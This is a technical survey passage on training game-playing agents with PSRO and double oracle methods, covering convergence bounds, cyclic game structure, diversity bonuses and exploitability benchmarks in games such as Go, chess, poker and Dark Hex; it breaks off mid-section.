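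Lanctot and colleagues trained two agents at the same time to play laser tag on a grid, with each treating the other as part of its environment. Each agent sees 17 cells ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, and can fire a beam of light. Hitting the other agent twice earns a point and sends the target to a new starting position. The researchers repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from different runs.

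Let $\bar D$ be the average score of pairs that trained together and $\bar O$ the average score of pairs that did not, counting both agents' points. The measure of joint-policy correlation is the proportion lost:

$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}$$

| Map | Score with training partner | Score with a stranger | Loss, independent learners | Loss, parallel form of PSRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
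| small2 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| small3 | 23.1 | 9.1 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| small4 | 20.2 | 5.7 | 71.7% | 15.0% |

(The published percentages for small3 do not quite match the published scores, which give losses of about 61 and 13 per cent.)

The loss grew as the map got larger and the agents saw less of it at once. In two other games on similar grids, the loss was only 0.3 per cent when the agents collected apples and 2.2 per cent when each had to reach a destination. Lanctot and colleagues think these losses were small because the tasks need no coordination.

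The last column comes from a parallel form of PSRO called deep cognitive hierarchies, which fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once. Each policy trains against a mixture of slightly outdated copies of the opponent's policies, up to its own level. The figures are for ten levels, but most of the benefit came from the first few. On small4, the loss was 24.6 per cent with three levels and 15.6 per cent with five. When the agents used only their top-level policy after training, instead of drawing from the whole mixture, the loss rose to 14.7 per cent on small2 and 27 per cent on small3, but fell to 11.8 per cent on small4.

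The independent learners lost between a third and nearly three quarters of their score when they played agents from separate but identical training runs, which is about the mildest test of unfamiliar opposition there is. Training against a mixture clearly helps with such opponents. But a tagged agent loses no points, so a lower total means that the agents tagged each other less often, and neither was trying to exploit the other's habits. The results therefore don't measure exploitability, or show how much training against a mixture helps against an opponent that looks for weaknesses.

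### Why the loop must end, and why that promises little

With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite game. A best response never needs to randomise, so the loop adds only pure policies, which fix one action for each situation. Every round except the last adds at least one new policy, because a policy already in the set cannot beat the restricted equilibrium. A finite game has finitely many pure policies, so the loop must stop, at the latest once it has added them all.

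A player who may face 20 different situations, with three actions in each, has $3^{20}$ pure policies, or about 3.5 billion, and the proof does not rule out the loop adding all of them.

Something similar happens even in tiny games. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which player 1 chooses one of two rock-paper-scissors tables, where both players then play. Player 2 has nine pure policies, such as "rock at the first table, paper at the second". Three would be enough, because player 2 cannot lose on average when choosing with equal probability among rock at both tables, paper at both and scissors at both. Yet in 122 of 150 runs with exact best responses, PSRO added all nine. PSRO mixes whole policies before the game starts, so it treats each combination of moves at the two tables as a separate policy.

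### The bigger-number game

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that double oracle can be extremely slow even when the solution is a single pure policy. The proof uses a game simple enough to work through by hand.

Each player secretly picks a whole number from 0 to 7. The bigger number wins one point from the other player, or two points if it is bigger by exactly one. Equal numbers score nothing. The best policy is obviously to pick 7, which never loses. Suppose that both players start with only 0 in their sets:

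| Round | Numbers in each set | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response | What it wins | What 7 would win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 to 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 to 7 | 7 | 7 (already in the set) | 0 | 0 |

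The largest number in the set beats all the others, so playing it is always the restricted equilibrium. The best response is always the next number up, because a narrow win scores double. Exploitability stays at 2, the maximum, for seven rounds and then drops to zero, so stopping after round 6 would leave an agent as exploitable as the initial one.

Anyone who hears the rules would pick 7, and 7 beats the agent in each of the first seven rounds. The loop doesn't add 7 sooner because another number always wins by more. So a strategy that is easy for people to find can stay uncovered for almost all of training, even with a perfect learner.

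A different meta-solver would not help. If the largest number in a mixture is $m$, then $m+1$ wins one point against every number in the mixture and an extra point whenever $m$ comes up, while any number above $m+1$ always wins exactly one point. The best response is therefore never higher than $m+1$, whatever weights the meta-solver sets, so the largest number in the set grows by at most one each round.

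This hardly matters with eight numbers, but Zhang and Sandholm show that a very small game can contain a huge range of numbers. The players write their numbers in binary, choosing one digit at a time without seeing the opponent's digits. Scoring only requires tracking whether the numbers are equal so far, whether one player is ahead by what may turn out to be exactly one, or whether the lead is already larger. With three digits, for example, 100 (four) beats 011 (three) by one. Once the digits first differ, a lead of exactly one remains possible only as long as the leader keeps choosing 0 and the other player keeps choosing 1. This takes only a few states per digit, so a game with $k$ digits has a number of states proportional to $k$ but contains $2^k$ numbers.

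They prove that double oracle, starting from random pure policies, needs a number of rounds proportional to $2^k$ on average, even to reach an approximate equilibrium. No ties arise, so a better tie-breaking rule would not help. With $k = 20$ digits, the game has fewer than 100 states, and its solution is to choose 1 every time. The larger of the two random starting numbers averages about two thirds of $2^{20}$, so the loop needs about 350,000 rounds to climb the remaining third. In PSRO, each round would require training new neural networks.

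The result is weaker for games where players see more. When both players observe the full state, Zhang and Sandholm's example drops the bonus for narrow wins, so every larger number is an equally good response. The loop is slow only if it always picks the smallest of them. If both players drew on one shared set and picked at random among the tied numbers, they would reach the largest of $2^{20}$ numbers after about 14 additions on average. For zero-sum tree-form games, the proof assumes the worst possible starting policies, restricted equilibria and best responses. Whether double oracle can be this slow on a tree without those assumptions is an open question.

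Sometimes the meta-solver causes the problem. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proved that for every $N$ and every meta-solver that uses only the restricted payoff table, there is a game with $N$ policies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all $N$ policies first. This result covers all the rules in the table above that work from finished policies. Such a meta-solver always gives the same output for the same table, so someone who knows the rule can design the rest of the game to produce this worst case.

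These games are not necessarily inherently hard. Zhang and colleagues show that some of them have an equilibrium using only $S$ policies, which a different meta-solver would reach within $S+2$ rounds. But that meta-solver requires the payoffs of policies the algorithm has not found yet, so in practice they propose training several candidate responses and keeping the one that most improves the whole set.

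### How much the worst cases matter in practice

Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that double oracle methods usually converge quickly. Tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play in StarCraft and in Barrage Stratego, a shortened form of the board game Stratego, even though both games have far too many states to list. Nothing suggests that these games contain a chain of policies like the one in the bigger-number game, where each policy is the best reply only to the one before it.

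This is good evidence that PSRO produces strong players, but weaker evidence of coverage. In the robot problem, the upper and lower bounds proved after a few dozen rounds that the answer was right. Nobody can compute those bounds in Stratego or StarCraft, so researchers generally stop when the budget runs out or the agent plays well enough. An agent that still had many rounds of improvement ahead would look the same to them, since each new policy beats the mixture before it.

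Several variants have better guarantees. Branislav Bošanský and colleagues published a sequence-form double oracle in 2014, and McAleer and colleagues followed it with extensive-form double oracle (XDO). Both are designed for game trees and need a number of rounds at most polynomial in the size of the game. In each situation, XDO's restricted game allows a player any action that at least one policy in the set would take there. Every round but the last must add a new action in some situation, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of situations.

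The bigger-number game shows how much this can save, if each digit counts as one situation. If XDO starts with 000, the best response is 001, which lets the last digit be 0 or 1. The best response to 001 is 010, which lets the middle digit vary too. The restricted game then contains every number from 000 to 011, even though 011 was never added. The best response to 011 is 100, which makes all eight numbers available. XDO finishes after three additions, whereas double oracle needs seven. With 20 digits, XDO would need 20 additions.

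In Leduc poker, with exact best responses, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than PSRO was after 150. But Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) showed in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* that XDO can need exponentially many samples, because it halves the permitted error each time it expands the restricted game. With the usual solvers, halving the error takes about four times as much work, so 30 expansions could multiply the work by $10^{18}$. Their periodic double oracle instead looks for new best responses at set intervals, and the total work it needs is polynomial in the number of situations.

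A polynomial guarantee is of limited use when the game is enormous. Limit Texas hold'em has so many situations that a bound of one round per situation gives no practical assurance. The guarantees also assume exact or nearly exact best responses, and McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning guarantees neither.

### What a best response to the current mixture can miss

A best response only has to do well against the mixture it trained against. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) stresses that it is not guaranteed to stay strong when the opponent changes strategy. This leaves gaps in coverage even if the learner works perfectly.

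A counter-strategy may lose to the current mixture and still beat the final agent. For example, scissors loses every game while the mixture is pure rock, so reinforcement learning avoids it until the mixture has moved to paper. In a run that continues to the end, such a shift always comes for any strategy that still matters. In a run of 50 or 100 rounds it may not, and the final agent has never faced the strategies that its own latest changes made effective. The 7 in the bigger-number game is a worse case, because it beats the mixture from the start but is still added only in a later round.

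The learner also gets no training in situations that the mixture never reaches, a gap that neural fictitious self-play shares. An exact best response in a later round would exploit any blunder there and so reveal it. Projected replicator dynamics gives every old policy a minimum weight, which widens the range of situations the learner sees, but only to those the old policies reach.

Zhou and colleagues train the mixture and the best response against each other, so that the learner faces the least exploitable mixture. They prove that if both are solved exactly, exploitability never rises from one round to the next. But the mixture can still contain only policies already in the set. In the bigger-number game, 7 would win at least one point from any mixture of smaller numbers.

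The other kind of gap comes from the learner. Bighashdel and colleagues give the condition under which the convergence proof allows imperfect best responses: whenever a policy exists that beats the current mixture, the learner must have some chance of finding one, though not necessarily the best one. In the bigger-number game, a learner that accepted any winning number would usually finish much sooner than a perfect one. But a learner that can never find a certain kind of strategy breaks the condition, and the loop has no way to detect this.

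If PSRO uses the learner from the previous section, which never discovers scissors, it starts with rock, adds paper, finds nothing that beats paper, and stops. The resulting agent loses every game to scissors, yet its measured gap is exactly zero, whereas fictitious play still showed a small gap. The same learning algorithm produces the policies and runs the stopping test, so the test cannot detect a strategy that the learner never finds. A better meta-solver cannot fix this, because it only changes the weights on policies the learner has already found.

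## How many different opponents a game demands

Double oracle takes many rounds in the bigger-number game, but it never needs more than one opponent at a time, because a number that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones. Rock-paper-scissors takes only a few rounds, but a learner that trains against one opponent at a time keeps cycling through the same three moves. The number of opponents needed for training therefore depends more on how cyclic a game is than on how big it is. Several groups have tried to measure this in real games.

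### Splitting results into skill and cycles

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to calculate a game's transitive and cyclic parts from a finite table of results. Let $A_{ij}$ be agent $i$'s probability of beating agent $j$, minus one half. An agent's skill $r_i$ is its average over all $n$ agents in the table, and the cyclic part $C_{ij}$ is whatever skill leaves unexplained:

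$$r_i=\frac1n\sum_j A_{ij},\qquad A_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+C_{ij}$$

(The paper uses log odds, which are infinite when one agent always wins. Plain win rates avoid this problem.)

One of the paper's examples involves three Go programs. Two are variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other with a policy network, which suggests moves. The third is Zen, an older program. The policy version has a skill of +10.0 percentage points, the value version +3.3 and Zen −13.3.

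| Match-up | First program's win rate | Skill part | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value version against policy version | 70% | −6.7 | +26.7 |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | +23.3 | +26.7 |
| Zen against value version | 60% | −16.7 | +26.7 |

Adding the last two columns to 50 gives the win rate. Skill alone predicts the wrong winner in two of the three match-ups. Elo ratings, the usual rating system in chess, predict the wrong winner in the same two.

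Skill also depends on who else is in the table. Adding two more copies of the policy version raises the value version's skill to +10 and lowers the policy version's to +6, so they swap places even though neither plays differently. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever results are not purely transitive, at least two ways of scheduling the matches lead to different long-run Elo ratings. Zen ranks first if the value version plays both of the other programs and they never play each other, but last if the policy version plays both of the others instead.

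A game can have a large cyclic part without containing a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51 per cent of the time, while B beats C 99 per cent of the time. The order is A, B, C, but the formula gives B more skill than A and a cyclic part of 16 points. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, show that Elo ratings go wrong in games of this kind. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes a game with no cycles that a related method splits into two purely cyclic parts. Looking for the cycles themselves is a safer way to find out how many opponents a game requires.

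### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy share a shape. With height as skill and width as the amount of cycling, the shape is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow at the top. They reason that people enjoy games that reward practice, which requires a strong transitive part, and in which styles counter one another, which creates cycles. They expect style to matter less among the best players. The strategies at the bottom try to lose, and few of them manage to lose to everyone.

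"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can contain very long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. If each player can send $n$ bits of information through moves while both results are still possible, then for any pattern of wins and losses among $2^n$ strategies, the game contains strategies that produce it. Each strategy encodes its own number in its opening moves, decodes the opponent's number, looks up which of them is supposed to win, and then plays to win or to lose. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 such strategies. In Go, each player can fill half the board in an order that encodes about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

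No population could include all of these strategies, but they are generally weak and people are unlikely to play them. The theorem doesn't show that cycles become rarer as strategies get stronger, so Czarnecki and colleagues rely on experiments for that.

### Layers and population size

The link to population size is clearest in a layered game, in which every strategy in a layer beats every strategy in all the weaker layers, so cycles can only occur within a layer. The layers get wider up to some point and then narrower again.

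Suppose a training program keeps a fixed-size population and repeatedly replaces a member with a new strategy that beats every current member. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that training converges if the population is at least as large as the widest layer. If some member is already above the widest layer, the population only needs to be as large as the strongest layer it has reached.

This works because a strategy that beats every member must come from the strongest member's layer or a higher one. Once the population contains a whole layer, no strategy in that layer can beat every member, so the next strategy must come from a higher layer. A population of three is therefore enough for a layer that works like rock-paper-scissors. Two would also be enough, since no move beats both rock and paper, so the size given by the theorem is sufficient but not always the smallest possible.

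A game with many layers does not necessarily require a large population. In the bigger-number game, each number is its own layer, so a population of one is enough however many layers there are.

The result holds whichever winning strategy the learner finds, provided it finds one whenever one exists. A learner with a blind spot again fails this condition. Nobody can know the width of the widest layer without searching the whole game tree, which would be enough to solve the game directly. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore offer the theorem as an explanation of why limited populations can work. It would also explain why programs that start from human games or use search can manage with simpler training methods, since they would start in the narrower part of the spinning top.

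Real games do not divide neatly into layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser grouping called Nash clusters:

1. Find an equilibrium of the whole table. The strategies that it uses with positive probability form the strongest cluster.
2. Remove those strategies and find an equilibrium of what remains. This gives the next cluster.
3. Repeat until no strategies are left.

Where there are several equilibria, the clustering uses the one that spreads its probability most evenly. Each cluster, as a group, beats or ties with every later one, although individual members may not. The three Go programs form a single cluster, whose equilibrium uses the value version 62.5 per cent of the time, Zen 25 per cent and the policy version 12.5 per cent, even though the policy version has the highest skill score.

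If a population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats all its members must belong to a stronger cluster. But this guarantees only one step of progress, because the population may not contain all of the next cluster.

### Nine sampled games

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the spinning-top shape in tic-tac-toe, misère tic-tac-toe (where completing a line loses), Connect Four, 3-by-3 Hex, Go and Quoridor on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, and StarCraft II. Even tic-tac-toe has around $10^{567}$ pure strategies, so they had to sample them.

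The paper used standard search programs to generate 2,000 agents for each board game. It varied how far ahead the programs looked, made some of them try to lose, and used 50 random seeds for each setting so that agents of similar strength would play differently. Removing agents with identical results left about 1,000 per game. For StarCraft, the paper used 900 agents from AlphaStar's training league.

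All nine games had small clusters at the top and bottom and larger ones in between. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several fields, the clusters instead kept growing as play improved, because good players have to randomise over every rearrangement of their units.

They also simulated training within each table. The population started with the weakest agents, and at each step the weakest agent that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies. Above a critical size, training reached the best strategies in almost all the experiments. A single agent was enough in a game with perfect Elo ratings, but no population was large enough in a purely cyclic game.

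The sampling probably explains part of the shape. The search agents move at random only when they cannot see the end of the game. Tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex last at most nine moves, so an agent that looks nine moves ahead never has to guess. All 50 versions of it play identically, and removing duplicates leaves one. The top of the sample would therefore be narrow even if strong play were varied. (A separate calculation for tic-tac-toe, which did not use a sample, found that the guaranteed cycle length falls as agents look further ahead. But this is a lower bound, and a falling lower bound does not prove that the cycles get shorter.)

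The StarCraft sample has a different bias. None of its agents played to lose, but the early ones look as if they did because the later ones all trained to beat them. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects AlphaStar's training and may not describe StarCraft itself.

Randomly generated games can also have the spinning-top shape. Czarnecki and colleagues gave each strategy a random strength from a bell curve and added random noise to every match-up. Most strategies then have middling strength, so noise reverses results and creates cycles most often among them. The paper presents this as a possible model of real games, but it also means that a spinning top may reflect little more than the level of strength at which most of the sampled strategies lie.

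### Human chess

Search programs do not play like people, even when programmers weaken them to a human level. For *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) therefore used human games from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They report collecting more than a billion records. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games a month, so each yearly table contains about 1.4 million games.

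In these tables, a "strategy" is a range of ratings, and each entry is the average result of players in one range against players in another, counting both colours. Cycling was greatest at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020 and on both sites, whether measured by cluster size or by the number of three-way cycles. Most players are rated in this range, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that they get stuck there because they face so many counter-strategies.

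They also repeated the simulated training, which converged with populations of 50 or more. They attribute this to clusters never being much larger than 50. They conclude that training for games like chess needs large and diverse populations.

However, the 50 are rating ranges, not opponents or styles of play. Each range averages the games of many people, so if attacking players tend to beat cautious ones with the same rating, the average doesn't show it. The number also depends on how narrow the ranges are, and it is weak evidence of how many opponents a chess program should train against.

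The peak may also be partly an artefact. Where the sample contained no games between two rating ranges, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo ratings predict. Elo predictions contain no cycles, so the sparsely populated top and bottom of the scale will look more transitive than the middle.

Noise could also add false cycles. Two players whose ratings differ by 10 points should score almost equally, and they would have to play nearly 5,000 games before the expected difference in their scores was twice the statistical error. With narrow rating ranges and fewer games than that, chance would often decide which range appears to beat its neighbour.

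Bertrand and colleagues provide some evidence about noise by comparing individual players across 4.7 million Lichess games, each with one player rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, the main pattern was fully transitive. In StarCraft tournament data, the main pattern was less transitive than in chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

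This suggests that some apparent cycles in chess disappear with more data. But the spinning top hypothesis also predicts this result for strong players, and the data contain no players rated 1300 to 1700 to compare them with. The method also covers only the largest pattern, so smaller cycles could remain.

### Strategies missing from the sample

A more basic limitation of all these measurements is that the table cannot include a counter-strategy nobody sampled. In Go, the attacker that Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Go is therefore not a layered game in which a program near the top beats everything in the layers below. A table containing only KataGo and an amateur has two layers of one strategy each, but adding the attacker merges them into a single layer of three.

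A larger sample of human games would probably not have helped. Humans can play the strategy, but they seem to have learned it only from the attacker.

Adding strategies to a table can merge or widen its layers but never split one, so a sample can underestimate the width of the game's widest layer but not overestimate it. When simulated training converges with a population of 50, it has reached only the best strategy in the table. The narrow top is the least secure part of the hypothesis because it depends on there being no undiscovered strategy that beats the strongest players.

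### Rewarding diversity

Since nobody can say how many opponents a large game demands, many versions of PSRO instead try to make the opponents they have as different as possible. They add a bonus to the usual goal of beating the current mixture $\sigma$:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\,D(\pi)$$

Here $D$ measures how much the new policy $\pi$ differs from the existing ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that difference. Liu, Jia and colleagues combined two such measures in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021), and Yao and colleagues proposed another in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023).

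| Type of diversity | What earns the bonus | How a policy can earn it without closing a weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural | Reaching different situations or acting differently in them | The differences may not affect who wins |
| Response | A pattern of results that no mixture of existing policies produces | The policy may simply lose to different opponents |
| Policy-space | Choices of action that are far from those of every mixture of existing policies | The new options may not help against the best attacker |

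An earlier approach, by Balduzzi and colleagues, rewards policies for beating one another. Their "effective diversity" counts only the policies that the equilibrium uses:

$$d=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\max(\phi_{ij},0)$$

where $p_i$ is policy $i$'s weight in the equilibrium and $\phi_{ij}$ is its result against policy $j$. In rock-paper-scissors $d$ is one third, while in a population with one dominant policy it is zero. To increase it, they train each policy only against the opponents that it already beats or ties with. Training rock against paper, they argue, would make rock more like scissors and so reduce variety.

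In two resource-allocation games, one of them Blotto, the resulting populations beat those that ordinary PSRO and fictitious play produced with the same number of training runs. But contests between populations don't measure exploitability. Balduzzi and colleagues also wanted their agents to take advantage of weak opponents, which requires more variety than playing safely does.

Response diversity and effective diversity are both meant to enlarge what Balduzzi and colleagues call the gamescape, the set of all patterns of results that mixtures of the population can produce. Yao and colleagues prove that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting closer to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a population whose only policy plays all three moves equally often has the smallest possible gamescape, a single point, yet nothing can exploit it. A population of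 one rock player and one paper player has a larger gamescape, but even its best mixture, one third rock and two thirds paper, loses a third of a point per game to scissors.

Yao and colleagues therefore judge a population by the exploitability of its best mixture, allowing the attacker to use any policy in the game. Liu and colleagues had proposed a similar test. Adding a policy can never make this score worse, because the mixture can give the new policy zero weight. This is the argument for policy-space diversity, which tries to enlarge the set of available mixtures. But adding a policy may not improve the score, and the score, like exploitability itself, is infeasible to compute in large games.

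A bonus for difference can still help when a learner has never tried some strategies, a problem that a better meta-solver cannot fix. For example, a learner that has settled on rock and paper because it has never tried anything else would earn the bonus for trying scissors. This is almost certain to work in a game with three moves, but in Go or StarCraft there are vastly more ways to play differently than to play well, and the bonus alone does not favour the few that would expose a weakness.

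## Experiments in games where exploitability can be measured

A diversity bonus, or any other change to training, improves coverage only if it leaves the agent with fewer weaknesses. Nobody can check this directly in Go or StarCraft, but in a small enough game a computer can calculate exploitability exactly, taking every possible counter-strategy into account.

Studies of deep learning in games with hidden information have mostly measured exact exploitability in tiny games, partly because few programs for larger ones were publicly available. Leduc poker, the usual test, has 936 situations that a player can tell apart. Rudolph and colleagues list two dozen earlier papers of this kind, and the largest game for which any reports exact exploitability has 24,576 such situations. They argue that these games test the wrong skill, because an agent does well by learning very precise probabilities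 for a few situations that come up constantly, whereas a large game requires sensible play in situations the agent has never seen.

### Five larger games

They therefore wrote fast exploitability programs for five bigger games:

| Game | Distinguishable situations | Game states | Player 1's average result at equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 19.9 billion | 0.67 |
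| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion | 0.55 |
| Dark Hex, 3 by 3 | 6.1 million | 19.1 billion | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 by 3 | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion | 0.38 |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 236 million | 0.02 |

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. In the phantom and dark games, players cannot see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell must choose another, except in the abrupt versions, where the player loses the turn. In Liar's Dice, players roll in secret and take turns making higher claims about all the dice until one challenges the other's claim.

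The programs avoid storing the whole game tree by describing a policy as a list $x$, with one entry for each sequence of a player's own moves and observations. Each entry is the probability that the player's choices allow that sequence. If $y$ is a similar list for the opponent and $A$ holds the payoffs, the expected result is $x^\top A y$. To find the best response to $y$, the program calculates $Ay$, which gives the value of every sequence, and then works backwards from the end of the game, picking the best move in each situation.

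A win scores 1 and a loss −1, so an agent with an exploitability of 1 loses every game to a best response. If there are no draws, an exploitability of 0.2 means that the best response wins 60 per cent of games.

### Seven algorithms and 7,000 training runs

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms, including the original forms of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO. They also tested ESCHER, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation. For each action in each situation, counterfactual regret minimisation keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the policy it used. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, and the average of its policies converges to an equilibrium.

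Three others, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), were general-purpose policy-gradient methods. Such methods adjust a network's action probabilities directly, making an action more likely if it did better than expected. In these three cases, the network trained by playing against its current version. The seventh, R-NaD, is a more specialised policy-gradient method that Perolat and colleagues used for Stratego in 2022.

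For each algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings, mostly by multiplying the default values by random factors between one eighth and eight. They ran each combination three times, for 10 million steps per run. They then did ten new runs of each of the best five combinations, so that a lucky first result would not count. Across all algorithms and games, the 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 final runs took more than 345,000 processor hours.

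The three general policy-gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but were usually worse. PSRO was far behind except in Dark Hex, where some runs found an equilibrium and others with the same settings didn't. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

Most of the results appear only as plots, but the paper gives enough figures to show how large the differences are. The exact methods in this table use no neural networks:

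| Exploitability | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact regret minimisation, 512 rounds | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Exact fictitious play, 512 rounds | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| MMD, 10 million steps (approximate) | 0.20 | 0.14 | not given |
| PSRO, level reached by the best tenth of settings | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| PSRO, median setting | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

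The MMD figures are less reliable than the others because they come from a test of whether the new code reproduced earlier published results, but the gap is very large. In abrupt Dark Hex, a best response would win about 60 per cent of games against the MMD agent and at least 87 per cent against nine tenths of the PSRO agents.

Fictitious play is slow here even with perfect best responses. After 512 rounds it is about as exploitable as MMD, which never computes a full best response. PSRO's problem is how to divide its training budget. When Rudolph and colleagues let it train each best response for up to 160,000 games instead of 8,000, the results got worse, and even the best tenth of settings in abrupt Dark Hex only reduced exploitability to 0.93. At roughly ten moves a game, 160,000 games use 1.6 million steps, so the whole budget allows about six best responses. Shorter training allows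 more rounds but produces poor best responses.

Regret minimisation is easily the best of the exact methods in the table, but its neural version, ESCHER, came last. ESCHER gathers its training data by choosing actions at random, and Rudolph and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to sample enough of the play that matters. A method's ranking with exact calculations is therefore a poor guide to its ranking with a neural network.

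### Why regularisation can stop the cycling

MMD shows most clearly how self-play can avoid going round in circles. In each situation, it replaces the current policy $\pi_t$ with

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ against the current opponent, and KL measures how far apart two policies are. The first term favours actions that win now. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy $\rho$, usually one that chooses every action with equal probability. The third keeps each change to the policy small.

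In rock-paper-scissors, one can work out the effect by hand. Suppose the agent plays itself and starts near the equilibrium. Each update then multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by about

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2/3}}{1+\alpha\eta}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and no pull towards $\rho$ ($\alpha=0$), this factor is slightly more than 1. The agent circles the equilibrium and drifts outwards, and its distance doubles about every 420 updates. Smaller updates slow this drift but don't stop it. With $\alpha=0.05$, the factor is slightly less than 1, so the agent spirals inwards and halves its distance about every 210 updates.

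In games where the equilibrium is not uniform, the pull also keeps the agent slightly away from it. So $\alpha$ has to be large enough to stop the cycling but not so large that it distorts the policy.

PPO and PPG both limit the size of each update and give a bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the choice of action. The size of this bonus greatly affected exploitability. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2 on average, while seven popular software libraries set it to between 0 and 0.01 by default. These low defaults may be why self-play did so badly in earlier papers, since researchers had little reason to tune a baseline.

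### How far the result goes

The same suspicion applies in the other direction, since Rudolph and colleagues expected policy gradients to win and two of them had helped develop MMD. They began tuning the policy-gradient methods from an entropy bonus of 0.05, based on earlier work that included two of the same games. For neural fictitious self-play, they began from settings for Leduc poker, which has several thousand times fewer situations than any of the five games. Good settings for neural fictitious self-play may therefore lie outside the range they searched. They acknowledge this and have published their settings and software so that others can look for better ones.

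They also acknowledge that four of the five games are fairly similar, and that they tested only the original forms of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, both of which have many later variants. Preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. The comparison is therefore strong evidence about how much coverage each method provides after a modest amount of training, but not about how much PSRO would eventually provide. The theorems in favour of PSRO and fictitious play concern only the eventual result.

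### Choosing better policies to add

Several papers from 2026 try to make PSRO more efficient. Global PSRO, by Zhang and colleagues, changes which policies join the set. Its criterion is the one Yao and colleagues use to judge a population $\Pi^r$, the exploitability of its best mixture, or population exploitability:

$$\mathcal{PE}(\Pi^r)=\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(\Pi^r)}\;\max_{\pi}\;U(\pi,\sigma)$$

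Here $\sigma$ is a mixture of the set's policies and $\pi$ is any policy in the game. In each round, the algorithm takes one mixture from an ordinary meta-solver and several at random, and trains a candidate response to each. It then estimates the population exploitability with each candidate added and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest value, along with the attacker it trained for that estimate. One network represents all the candidates, with the mixture as part of its input, because training them separately would take too much compute.

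The largest test was 13-card Goofspiel, in which players simultaneously bid cards for a series of prizes. After 153.6 million steps, Zhang and colleagues estimate their method's population exploitability at 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with an equilibrium meta-solver and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. Their method also had lower population exploitability in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, but ordinary PSRO did slightly better in Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Choosing among the same candidates at random removed much of the benefit, so the improvement comes largely from how candidates are selected, not just from having more of them.

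### Changing the weights

Other work leaves the best responses alone and changes how the meta-solver weights them. In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang and colleagues start from online double oracle, which adjusts the weights a little after every round instead of solving the restricted game. Whenever it adds a policy, online double oracle resets all the weights to be equal and so discards what it has learned. Virtual double oracle instead gives the newcomer the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start:

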